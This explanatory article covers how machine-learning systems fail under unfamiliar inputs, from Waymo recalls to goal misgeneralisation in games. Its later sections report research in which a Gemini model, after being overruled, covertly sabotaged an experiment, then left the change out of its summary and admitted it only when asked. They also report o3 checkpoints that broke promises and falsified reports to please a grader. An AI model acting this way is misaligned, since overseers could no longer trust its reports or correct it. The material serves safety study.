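# How safety-critical AI behaves in unexpected situations, and how its protective systems fail

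## What counts as an unexpected situation, and what protective systems are for

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or severely damage property or the environment. Pacemakers, railway signals, flight controls and nuclear reactor controls are long-standing examples. Engineers traditionally wrote rules for what such a system should do, then checked the finished product against them. Machine learning replaces many of those rules with examples. A developer might collect labelled photographs of streets, and an algorithm then adjusts a model until it labels most of them correctly. Such models now steer cars and assist pilots and clinicians. Large language models, which learn from text and produce text, also act as software agents that run commands and change files for their users.

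All these systems eventually meet situations that neither their designers nor their training data covered. This is nearly unavoidable because engineers tend to use machine learning for tasks they cannot fully specify, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). Because nobody can list every way a pedestrian may look, nobody can predict every pedestrian a detector will miss. The model's confidence is a poor warning, since a neural network can be highly confident and wrong, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues stress in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024). Protective systems are meant to prevent a model's mistakes from injuring people.

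A driverless car may come to a traffic light that has lost power. This situation is unusual, because traffic lights nearly always work and few training images will show a dark one, but designers can still foresee it. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, a crossing where drivers take turns. If the designers had never thought about power cuts, the car would have no rule for the dark signal, even though the camera image would barely differ from an ordinary one (the same pole and housing, with three dark discs instead of two). The input would then be unforeseen without looking unusual. A signal that a storm has left hanging from its cable, with a police officer directing traffic underneath, may well be both unusual and unforeseen. Designers can also foresee a situation but misjudge its scale.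 In the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests for confirmation piled up and some responses came late.

### Three overlapping sets

"Unexpected" is too loose a word for engineering, and three narrower notions do most of its work.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as place, weather, speed and time of day. The term comes from the car industry, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives it a legal definition. An ODD can be quite exact. Dario and colleagues study a model that finds the runway in camera images during landing, and their ODD requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft with at most 10 degrees of roll inside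 a cone that runs from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles before the runway.

The training distribution is the population of inputs from which the training data are sampled. An input from outside it is out-of-distribution (OOD), and a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use is a distribution shift. The boundary of the training distribution is blurred. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) find no principled way to decide how much brightening makes a photograph OOD. They argue that, strictly, only the training images themselves are certain to be in the distribution.

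The model scope is the set of inputs on which a particular model gives acceptable answers, whether or not they resemble its training data. Guérin and colleagues write it as

D_f = { x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x) },

where X is the set of all possible inputs, f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) the correct one. The definition is sharp, but nobody can draw the set in advance, because that would take the correct answer for every possible input. Developers can only estimate it from labelled test data. It also belongs to one model: retrain the network and the scope changes, even if the training data stay the same.

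Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution and the model scope as partly overlapping regions, both inside the ODD. They present this as a choice. Safety authorities recommend collecting training data that represent the ODD, and inputs from outside it should never reach the model. But of the 12,212 training images in the public runway dataset they used, only 7,868 (64%) lay inside the stated ODD, and they had to discard the rest before training. That count considers only the aircraft's position and attitude, because the dataset does not record weather.

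The overlaps produce four regions that matter in practice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives an example of an input outside the ODD, a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car made for the European market. The model may read the sign correctly, but the car's safety argument does not cover the case. Other inputs are inside the ODD but unlike the training data, such as a rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian in a winter coat, seen by a detector whose training images all date from summer.

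A system can also make errors on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues tested a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. On unaltered test images of the same kind as its training images, it was right 93.7% of the time, so it misclassified about one in sixteen, including a plain photograph of a frog. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that Waymo's taxis have failed to stop for school buses. This may be another example, since school buses are common on American roads, but the failure alone doesn't show which part of the system erred.

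In the opposite case, the model handles an unfamiliar input well. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the test photographs by a factor of two, the network still classified 80.4% of them correctly. Accuracy fell to 55.2% at a factor of three and 37.9% at a factor of four. Unfamiliarity is therefore only a rough sign of error. A device that rejects everything unfamiliar will reject many correct answers and still accept the misread frog.

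### Changed appearance, new things, faults and attacks

The right remedy depends on how inputs have drifted from the training data. Under covariate shift, the same kinds of things look different, as when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night or in fog. If x is the input and y the correct label, the distribution p(x) changes while p(y|x), the relation between an image and its correct label, stays the same. Under semantic shift, new kinds of things appear or existing labels change meaning. For example, if a city changes the legal meaning of a road marking, the same image may need a different label.

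Papers define "semantic shift" differently. Dario and colleagues use it for both new classes of object and odd members of known classes. Ferreira and colleagues use it only for the odd members, such as an overturned truck, and call new classes "novelty". Their example of novelty is a dog that crosses the road in front of a model that has no label for dogs. A good model may recognise the overturned truck, but it cannot label the dog correctly, so no input of this kind can fall in the region "unfamiliar but handled well". A cleaner image or a second camera will not help, so the system has to respond safely without knowing what the object is.

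The European Commission's regulation treats hardware faults separately from other unexpected situations. It defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure as the end of some intended behaviour because of a fault. Functional safety concerns malfunctions, while operational safety concerns hazards that arise while every part works as built, such as a missed detection, low sun, fog or foreseeable misuse. Most unexpected inputs fall under operational safety, but hardware faults can produce them too. A camera with failing pixels delivers images unlike any in the training set, which is a form of covariate shift. A spare camera helps in this case, but in fog a second camera of the same type will mostly deliver the same useless picture.

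In a deliberate attack, someone alters the input to make the model fail. Ferreira and colleagues mention black lines on a road that a driving system mistakes for lane markings. Other attacks change an image so slightly that a person would not notice. Attacks differ from hazards such as bad weather because the attacker searches for the model's weak spots, so a low error rate in ordinary use is little evidence of safety against attack.

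### The protective layers, in the order in which they act

A protective layer is any part that designers add to prevent or limit harm when the main system makes a mistake. These layers form a chain with the model itself, which should make as few mistakes as possible.

1. The robust model comes first. Developers try to make its scope cover as much of the ODD as they can, and an input that the model handles correctly needs no further protection.
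2. A monitor checks inputs, internal states or outputs while the system runs, and raises an alarm or rejects a result. Dario and colleagues put three in a row. One compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the ODD. Another compares the brightness, saturation and similar properties of the image with those of the training images. The last acts after the model has run, and compares its internal values with those that accompanied correct detections in training.
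3. An override controller is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over or corrects the main one when a safety limit is near. Hodge and colleagues describe such a "safety filter", which changes or replaces a planned action that is likely to do harm.
4. A fallback is what the system does once it can no longer carry on as normal. For cars the European regulation calls it a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a "stable and stopped state".
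5. A human comes last. Under the same regulation a remote operator may order such a stop, or confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary vehicle proposes, but may not drive the vehicle.

Real systems do not always follow this order. A Waymo car at a dark traffic signal may request confirmation before any fallback begins. Language models have versions of the same parts. Their monitors include guard models, which are separate models that screen requests or replies, and activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal states to detect some property of the text or behaviour. Limits on which files or accounts an agent can access partly serve as an override controller.

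Monitors make two kinds of error, and Dario and colleagues measure both. Residual hazard is the share of cases in which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts its answer. Availability cost is the share in which the model is right and the monitor rejects its answer. A monitor that rejects everything has no residual hazard but is useless, so a fair comparison of monitors has to report both figures.

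Several protective layers can catch errors that a single layer would miss. If two layers each miss one dangerous error in a hundred, and do so independently, both will miss only one in ten thousand. A common-cause failure, in which one event or shared weakness defeats several protections at once, breaks this independence. For example, fog can blind both the model and the monitor.

### Stopping harmlessly or carrying on

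The right fallback depends on whether the system has a harmless state it can reach in time. A fail-safe system becomes harmless when it stops working. An infusion pump that detects a fault can stop pumping and sound an alarm, because the patient can usually wait for a nurse. Developers generally apply the same principle to driverless cars, programming them to stop when the right action is unclear (Fortune, 2025, citing the vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman).

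A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault. An aircraft needs this because it must keep moving to stay in the air, so it cannot make itself safe by stopping, as a car can. If a monitor rejects the runway detector's output a mile before touchdown, another source has to supply the aircraft's position, or the crew has to climb away and try again. In both cases the engines, the controls and some form of guidance must keep working. Designers achieve this with redundancy, meaning spare parts that can take over, and with diversity, meaning parts of different design that are less likely to share a weakness. A single component may still stop working. For example, an autopilot can disengage after a fault, provided that it leaves the aircraft steady and a pilot is ready to fly it.

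Cars are an intermediate case between the pump and the aircraft. Stopping in a motorway lane or in front of a fire engine can cause harm. Even pulling over requires the brakes, steering and perception to work for several seconds, so a fail-safe car has to be fail-operational at least until the manoeuvre ends. The European regulation therefore also allows milder responses, such as temporarily reducing the maximum speed.

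### What it means to safeguard values

Protective systems guard people and also the AI's values, meaning the limits and priorities its designers intend it to keep. A driverless car, for example, should not endanger anyone, even to make a trip quicker or more comfortable. Regulators have begun to turn such priorities into rules. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must run safety management systems that cover the driving system's whole life cycle (S&P Global, *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*). The European Commission considers a risk unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain (ODD).

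Designers can turn much of this into quantities that sensors measure. For a mobile robot in a factory, Ferreira and colleagues translate "must not collide with a human" into a comparison between the robot's braking distance and the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures. This is harder when the rule depends on what the obstacle is, because a learned model then has to identify it.

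Nearly every limit on a language model is of the harder sort. Designers may intend it not to deceive its user, not to help anyone make a poison, and not to delete files without permission. No sensor can measure something like deception. A check on such a limit has to interpret language, so it is often another learned model with its own scope. The boundaries of use are also vaguer. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes giving general AI systems an operational design domain, as cars have. This seems workable for a model inside a narrow product, such as an assistant that only books hospital appointments, but harder for a general chatbot, because people can type whatever they like into it. An agent can also do an unfamiliar task well and still break one of its designers' limits in the process.

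## What learned systems do when the situation is unfamiliar

Conventional software often fails visibly on an input its programmers did not plan for, by stopping with an error message or returning nothing. A neural network rarely does either, because it puts every input of the right size through the same arithmetic and produces an answer in the usual form. An image classifier will give a label and a confidence figure to a photograph of an ordinary street, a photograph of a flooded one or a square of random dots. The protective layers behind the model therefore get little warning from it that the situation is unfamiliar.

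### Why confidence can rise far from the data

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It first computes a score for each class, and a formula called softmax then turns the scores into percentages. If f_k(x) is the score of class k for the input x, and there are K classes, the confidence in class k is

p_k(x) = e^{f_k(x)} / (e^{f_1(x)} + … + e^{f_K(x)}).

The network's confidences across the classes it knows always add up to 100%, so it cannot output "none of these" unless its designers add that as a class.

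Suppose a toy classifier tells cars from pedestrians by one measurement, the object's width w in metres. After training, it gives "car" a score of 4(w − 1) and "pedestrian" a score that is always 0. With two classes, its confidence in "car" simplifies to 1 / (1 + e^{−4(w − 1)}).

| Object | Width | Confidence in "car" |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.5 m | 12% |
| Narrow car | 1.7 m | 94% |
| Ordinary car | 1.8 m | 96% |
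| Fallen tree | 4.0 m | 99.9994% |

The classifier is more confident that the tree is a car than it is about either real car, because wider objects were more likely to be cars in training and the tree is very wide. A rule that rejects every answer below 95% confidence would reject the narrow car and accept the tree. Another common correction divides all the scores by a constant, which lowers the network's confidence on every input. Dividing by two lowers it to 83% for the ordinary car but only to 99.75% for the tree.

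Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of real networks can be highly confident about inputs far from anything they were trained on. These networks are built from piecewise-linear units. The best known is the ReLU, which passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. As long as the same units stay switched on, each class score is a linear function of the input, f_k(x) = V_k · x + a_k. The input space divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own formula.

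Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it away from the data in a straight line. Because there are only finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one it never leaves. From there, every class score changes at a constant rate. The lead of the score with the highest rate grows without limit, so the network's confidence in that class approaches 100%. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided no region's formula gives two classes exactly the same rates. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would hardly ever break that condition. They also conclude that neither rescaling the scores nor adding an option to reject uncertain answers will catch these inputs.

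The theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues note. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no photograph can be arbitrarily far from the training photographs. The theorem also concerns only inputs very far from the training data. A pedestrian in a winter coat looks only slightly different from one in summer clothes, and a network may well be unsure about such a picture.

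Not every classifier behaves this way. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which score an input by how close it is to stored training examples. Far from all the examples, the scores fall to nearly zero and the confidence spreads evenly, at about 10% each for ten classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU design but adds an extra class, which comes to dominate the original ones as an input moves away from the data. With this extra class, the toy classifier could label the tree "something else".

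Many newer systems use transformers, a type of network that rescales its internal values at each stage, so the argument about ever-growing scores does not carry over directly. Some are vision-language models, which accept pictures and answer in text. These models are not limited to a list of classes, and can write "fallen tree" even if nobody made that a category. But they still use softmax to choose each piece of text from their vocabulary. The resulting probabilities measure how likely the words are to come next, not whether they describe the road correctly, so a fluent description of the wrong thing can receive high probabilities throughout.

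### Models that agree in testing and differ on the road

High confidence matters more because ordinary tests often can't reveal which models are wrong. A model can get the right answers for a reason that holds only in the test data. Researchers call this shortcut learning, where the model relies on a feature that usually accompanies the correct answer but does not determine it.

Suppose a developer trains two models to recognise closed traffic lanes and tests them on 500 pictures of closed lanes and 500 of open ones. Of the closed lanes, 490 have both an orange sign and a row of cones, five have only the sign, and five have only the cones. One model has learned to look for signs and the other for cones, so each makes five mistakes and is 99.5% accurate. Then road crews close some lanes at night with cones alone. The model that looks for signs misses all of these lanes. The other detects them,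 though it may also brake for a lorry carrying cones.

The test could not distinguish these two models, and the training data may not have favoured either of them. This problem, called underspecification, occurs when several rules fit the data equally well, so the data does not determine which one the network learns. The choice can depend on the random numbers used to start training. Shortcut learning describes a fault in what one model has learned, whereas underspecification explains why a developer who trains the same design twice may get the fault only once. To detect the fault, the developer needs test pictures that show the sign without the cones or the cones without the sign, since more pictures of the same kind would not help much. The developer has to think of this difference before testing for it.

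*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tests a version of the idea that a developer could pick the better model by checking how closely new inputs resemble familiar data inside each model. It uses radar images and 50 trained model instances. For each instance, it compares the accuracy on a set of test images with the share of those images whose internal values lie close to those of familiar data. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. Only one of the four datasets showed a statistically significant link, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.36. On another the correlation was 0.26, which could be chance, and on a third it was slightly negative. Instances with a larger share of images close to familiar data were therefore seldom much more accurate. Because this comparison is between whole models,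 familiarity could still help to sort good answers from bad ones within a single model.

### When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

Developers usually have to choose a model before they have data from the conditions that worry them, but ordinary test results are often informative. When accuracy on a shifted test set is plotted against ordinary accuracy for many image models, the points often lie close to a straight line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that once the line is known, a developer can predict a model's accuracy under the shift from its ordinary accuracy.

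For example, suppose a model with 80% ordinary accuracy gets 55% of foggy pictures right, and one with 90% gets 70% right. If other models fall on the same line, a new model with 86% ordinary accuracy should get about 64% right in fog. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, and an R² of 1 means every point lies exactly on the line. Under this pattern, the model that does better in ordinary tests also does better in fog, but every model in this example still loses at least 20 percentage points. Researchers also have to label foggy pictures and test several models on them before they can fit the line.

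The lane models show how the pattern can fail. They are equally accurate in ordinary conditions, so any line would predict the same result for both, but one fails on every lane closed with cones alone and the other fails on none. A line is most reliable when the models differ mainly in how well they have learned similar rules.

A model that fits its data well can still mislead. *Data Curation Matters* studies models trained on tables of data and warns of spurious predictions when the training material includes uncurated text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text). It also recommends caution about accuracy when some classes are rare. If 10 lanes in 1,000 are closed, a model that always answers "open" is 99% accurate but never identifies a closed lane. The paper therefore also plots macro F1, which scores each class separately and averages the scores, so that rare classes count as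 much as common ones. The model that always answers "open" would score about 0.5 out of 1.

The relation between a model's ordinary accuracy and its accuracy under shifted conditions has to be checked separately for each kind of shift, because the model that does best in fog may not do best in low sun. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) does this for 3,000 image transformer designs and eight shifted datasets. For each type of corruption, it ranks the designs by ordinary accuracy and by accuracy under that corruption, then computes how well the two rankings agree. A developer who expects fog can then look at the agreement for fog instead of an average that includes blur and cartoon drawings.

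The severity of a shift is hard to judge, because a change that is slight for a network may be large for a person, or the reverse. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) measures severity by human performance, testing whether each kind of distortion changes people's accuracy. Halving a picture's contrast changed their accuracy, as did turning it upside down. The evidence for a quarter turn was weaker, and one of the mildest distortions had no detectable effect. With this scale, researchers can compare people and networks on pictures that are about equally hard for people.

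None of these test sets closely resembles driving on a road. A driverless car acts on its outputs, and its actions change what its sensors detect next. It also runs the same software as the rest of its fleet, so a situation that one car mishandles can cause the same failure in every other car that encounters it.

### Waymo's flood and construction-zone recalls

Waymo's driverless taxis are unusually well documented because American manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. A recall of these cars means new software or new limits on where they may drive, with no visit to a workshop. Incidents are rare compared with the amount of uneventful driving. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the company's estimate that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human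 drivers.

A driverless car uses perception software to estimate what is around it and planning software to evaluate possible paths. An unfamiliar situation can make either one fail, or it can require a rule that the system lacks.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. The flood washed it into a creek (Navarro and Clayton, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026), but nobody was hurt.

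The defect was in how the cars responded to a flooded lane after detecting it. On higher-speed roads, they might slow down without stopping. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs would have added little, because the system had already detected the water. Perhaps the software was balancing the danger of the water against that of stopping in fast traffic, but the official report gives no cause.

On the day of the accident, Waymo shrank the operational design domain of all 3,791 affected cars as an interim remedy. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads that were likely to flood. This makes the cars less likely to encounter deep water, but it does not change what they do if they encounter it. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still developing the final remedy.

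The construction-zone incidents began in Phoenix a few days before the flood. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. The cars' perception failed, but better information could have prevented the incidents, because road authorities had planned the closures in advance. With the closures already on their maps, the cars would not have needed to read the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures.

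On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between rows of cones into closed freeway lanes where construction was under way. According to the official report, the system may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026), remembered that the car "started freaking out" near a point where the lanes were merging. That would fit a planner reacting to surrounding traffic, though a passenger cannot see how the software makes its decisions.

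A simplified planner shows why it is hard to tell whether a mistake comes from poor recognition or wrong priorities. Suppose the planner has to choose between staying in a merging lane beside a lorry, which it rates at 5 points of danger, and moving through a gap in the cones. It scores the gap by multiplying the danger of a closed lane, 20 points, by the estimated probability that the lane is closed. If that estimate is only 10%, the gap scores 0.1 × 20 = 2 points, and the car drives through. Better recognition could prevent the mistake by raising the estimate to 50%, and a change of priorities could prevent it by raising the danger of a closed lane to 100 points. Either change alone would raise the gap's score to 10 points, so the car would stay in its lane.

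Waymo's June recall covered 3,871 cars. The new software improved the recognition of construction zones and ranked them higher relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in such a zone, which is sensible because the car no longer needs a confident detection before slowing down. Other changes improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in these zones and allowed more help from remote staff. The update began on 16 June, freeway driving resumed from 25 June, and every driverless car had the software by 29 June.

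### The freeway ban and the limits of repair

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites the next official recall report, which lists eight events in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software so that its cars would encounter such lanes less often. Three more cars then entered lanes that a road crew had closed with cones.

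The order of these events matters because only an entry after the update can show that the update was insufficient. Rivers, who also draws on the recall documents, dates the three entries to 9 November, but Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives 5 November, citing a state spokesperson. The later date is more likely because it comes from the recall documents and fits KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, which places the entries in the week of 9 November.

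California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Its spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. The closed-lane recall covers 4,488 cars, and as of 30 November the only remedy was to keep them off freeways. Waymo said the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

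Wilkins quotes an official description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, so perception and planning were again both involved. The June update may still have helped. Eight events in five weeks cannot be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly, and the fleet had grown in the meantime. But the update clearly did not cover every way a crew can close a lane. Cone spacing varies, and only some closed lanes have signs. Each repair extends the model scope around the cases engineers have seen, and the next closure may lie outside it.

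Waymo has had similar trouble with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus with flashing red lights, then set off again before the lights had gone out or the stop arm had folded away. The report also mentions features that keep Waymo's cars from impeding priority vehicles, which suggests that a rule to wait for the bus conflicted with a rule to clear the way. In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the recall remedy had failed, because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo installed it, according to Claims Journal.

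### Traffic that people direct

California's order also cited a Waymo car that tried to pass a police "traffic break" on Interstate 280. During a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it, usually while somebody clears debris or an accident ahead. The car drove briefly onto the shoulder to get past, but the police blocked it.

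The car may have detected the patrol car correctly but seems not to have recognised what the manoeuvre meant, since a slow vehicle in front is normally something to overtake. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes encountering a traffic break after moving to California. Hogan had never heard of one, but slowed down and stayed behind because police officers who swerve across the road with their lights on probably don't want to be passed. A person can work out a suitable response from general knowledge of what police do, but a driving system needs to have learned something equivalent or to have a cautious default, such as never passing an emergency vehicle that is moving slowly with its lights on.

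The intersection recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Losing sight of the officer need not have caused a mistake by itself. A human driver whose view is blocked by a passing bus assumes that the officer's last signal still holds. The car therefore needs a rule for how long an instruction lasts once the officer is out of view. It may drive into crossing traffic if the instruction lapses too soon, or keep waiting after the officer has left if it lasts too long. Waymo completed an update for this problem on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

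Other cases are harder to settle with a single rule. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person who waves it through a red light is not a police officer, or if an officer sends it down a road that leads onto a freeway where it may not drive. In the second case, the car could understand everything correctly and still have to either disobey the officer or leave its operational design domain.

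## When skills carry over to new situations but values do not

A learned system can handle an unfamiliar situation skilfully and still do the wrong thing, because it pursues an aim its designers did not intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It can happen when training rewards behaviour that fits two aims equally well, and it becomes visible only in a new situation where those aims call for different behaviour. The two models of closed traffic lanes, one of which looked for signs and the other for cones, had a similar ambiguity in what they recognised, whereas goal misgeneralisation concerns what a system tries to achieve.

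### The coin at the end of the level

The first evidence came from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn reward. Agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent that was trying to go right earned the same reward as one that was trying to get the coin.

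The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the wall. They touched many coins by accident, because a coin often lies in the path of an agent running right. In a repetition with 100,000 training levels, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

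A little variety in training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Training does little to correct an agent that always runs right if the coin rarely lies elsewhere. If the coin lies elsewhere in one level in a thousand, the agent loses at most 0.01 points from an average reward of 10. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore studies training methods that select levels by regret, the gap between the reward an agent earns and the most it could have earned. A level in which the agent runs past the coin has a regret of 10 points, so the agent practises on such levels more often.

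Agents learned wrong aims in other games too. In one maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, they rewarded an agent only for opening chests while keys were scarce. When keys later became plentiful, the agent collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

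The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which developers reward an imperfect substitute for what they want. For example, in one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at answering correctly. CoinRun's reward was not misspecified, because only the coin earned points.

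### Why competence hides the failure

An agent that loses its skill in a new situation tends to fail visibly, by falling into lava or getting stuck. The CoinRun agent keeps its skill, so a monitor that counted deaths, delays and unfinished levels would record a success each time the agent reached the wall. Only a check on the coin itself would reveal the error. Langosco and colleagues also consider this kind of failure potentially more harmful, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes that an incompetent one never would.

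Their formal definition captures this combination of skill and failure. For an agent's path τ through the new environment, they compare

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

Here p_agt is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal R, and p_dev is its probability if the agent is an unoptimised program d. The weights η represent how plausible each goal or program was beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but p_agt is larger than p_dev on average, meaning the agent purposefully pursues something other than the intended goal.

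*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simulation that a misaligned language model's output can look normal. In a fictional AI laboratory, an agent running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment meant to remove certain internal representations from another model, and the project lead overruled the agent. The agent left a file of zeros where the training program would load it instead of the real data. The file had the right format, so the program ran for three hours and logged a success. The agent left the change out of its summary and admitted it only when the project lead asked directly about local modifications.

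Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. Most of the other eleven models sometimes blocked or altered the experiment openly, but only Kimi K2.6 did so covertly, in one run. These figures do not rank the models fairly, because Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by searching for failures in a few of them, including Gemini. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its runs that the situation might be a test. The simulation does not show which part of Gemini's training produced the behaviour.

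### One set of examples, two values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment structured much like CoinRun, but on language models. They first trained two copies of a small model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations expressing these preferences, which fit either explanation. Afterwards, the "affordable" copy preferred cheaper items in unrelated areas such as art and transport, while the "American" copy took more pro-American positions on political questions. The cheese conversations could not have determined which value each copy learned, because they were the same for both.

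Training can also spread a trait further than developers intend. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad behaviour in one narrow field, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in others. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that, for each pair of fields, the strength of a trait in the trained field is regularly related to its strength in the other. The effect also depends on which checkpoint (a saved stage of a model's training) receives the new training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the same insecure-code training made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer.

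### Models that side with their grader

Language models trained by reinforcement learning get their rewards from a grader, usually an automated process that scores their work. During training, doing what the developers want and doing what the grader rewards nearly always lead to the same behaviour. A model that has learned to aim for the grader's reward is a reward-seeker, and its ordinary results look just like those of a model that has learned to do what the developers want.

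Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two aims by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents according to which the grader prefers, say, double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. A second copy received documents with the preferences swapped. If f is the use of double quotes, G the grader and D the other authority, the measure is

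R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

where R is the share of programs that use double quotes. A model that writes them 80% of the time when the grader likes them and 30% when users do has a gap of 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents have to set the grader against someone else. Otherwise a model might adopt double quotes because it inferred that users wanted them too.

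The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

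Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards completing the task | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's rate of 87% was close to the model's rate before it had trained on any of the documents. The model became honest mainly when it believed honesty would score well, so a good result on an honesty test would be weak evidence of how it behaves without a grader. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

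Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests were also more sensitive to the grader. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one such version of the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in a version of Kimi K2.5.

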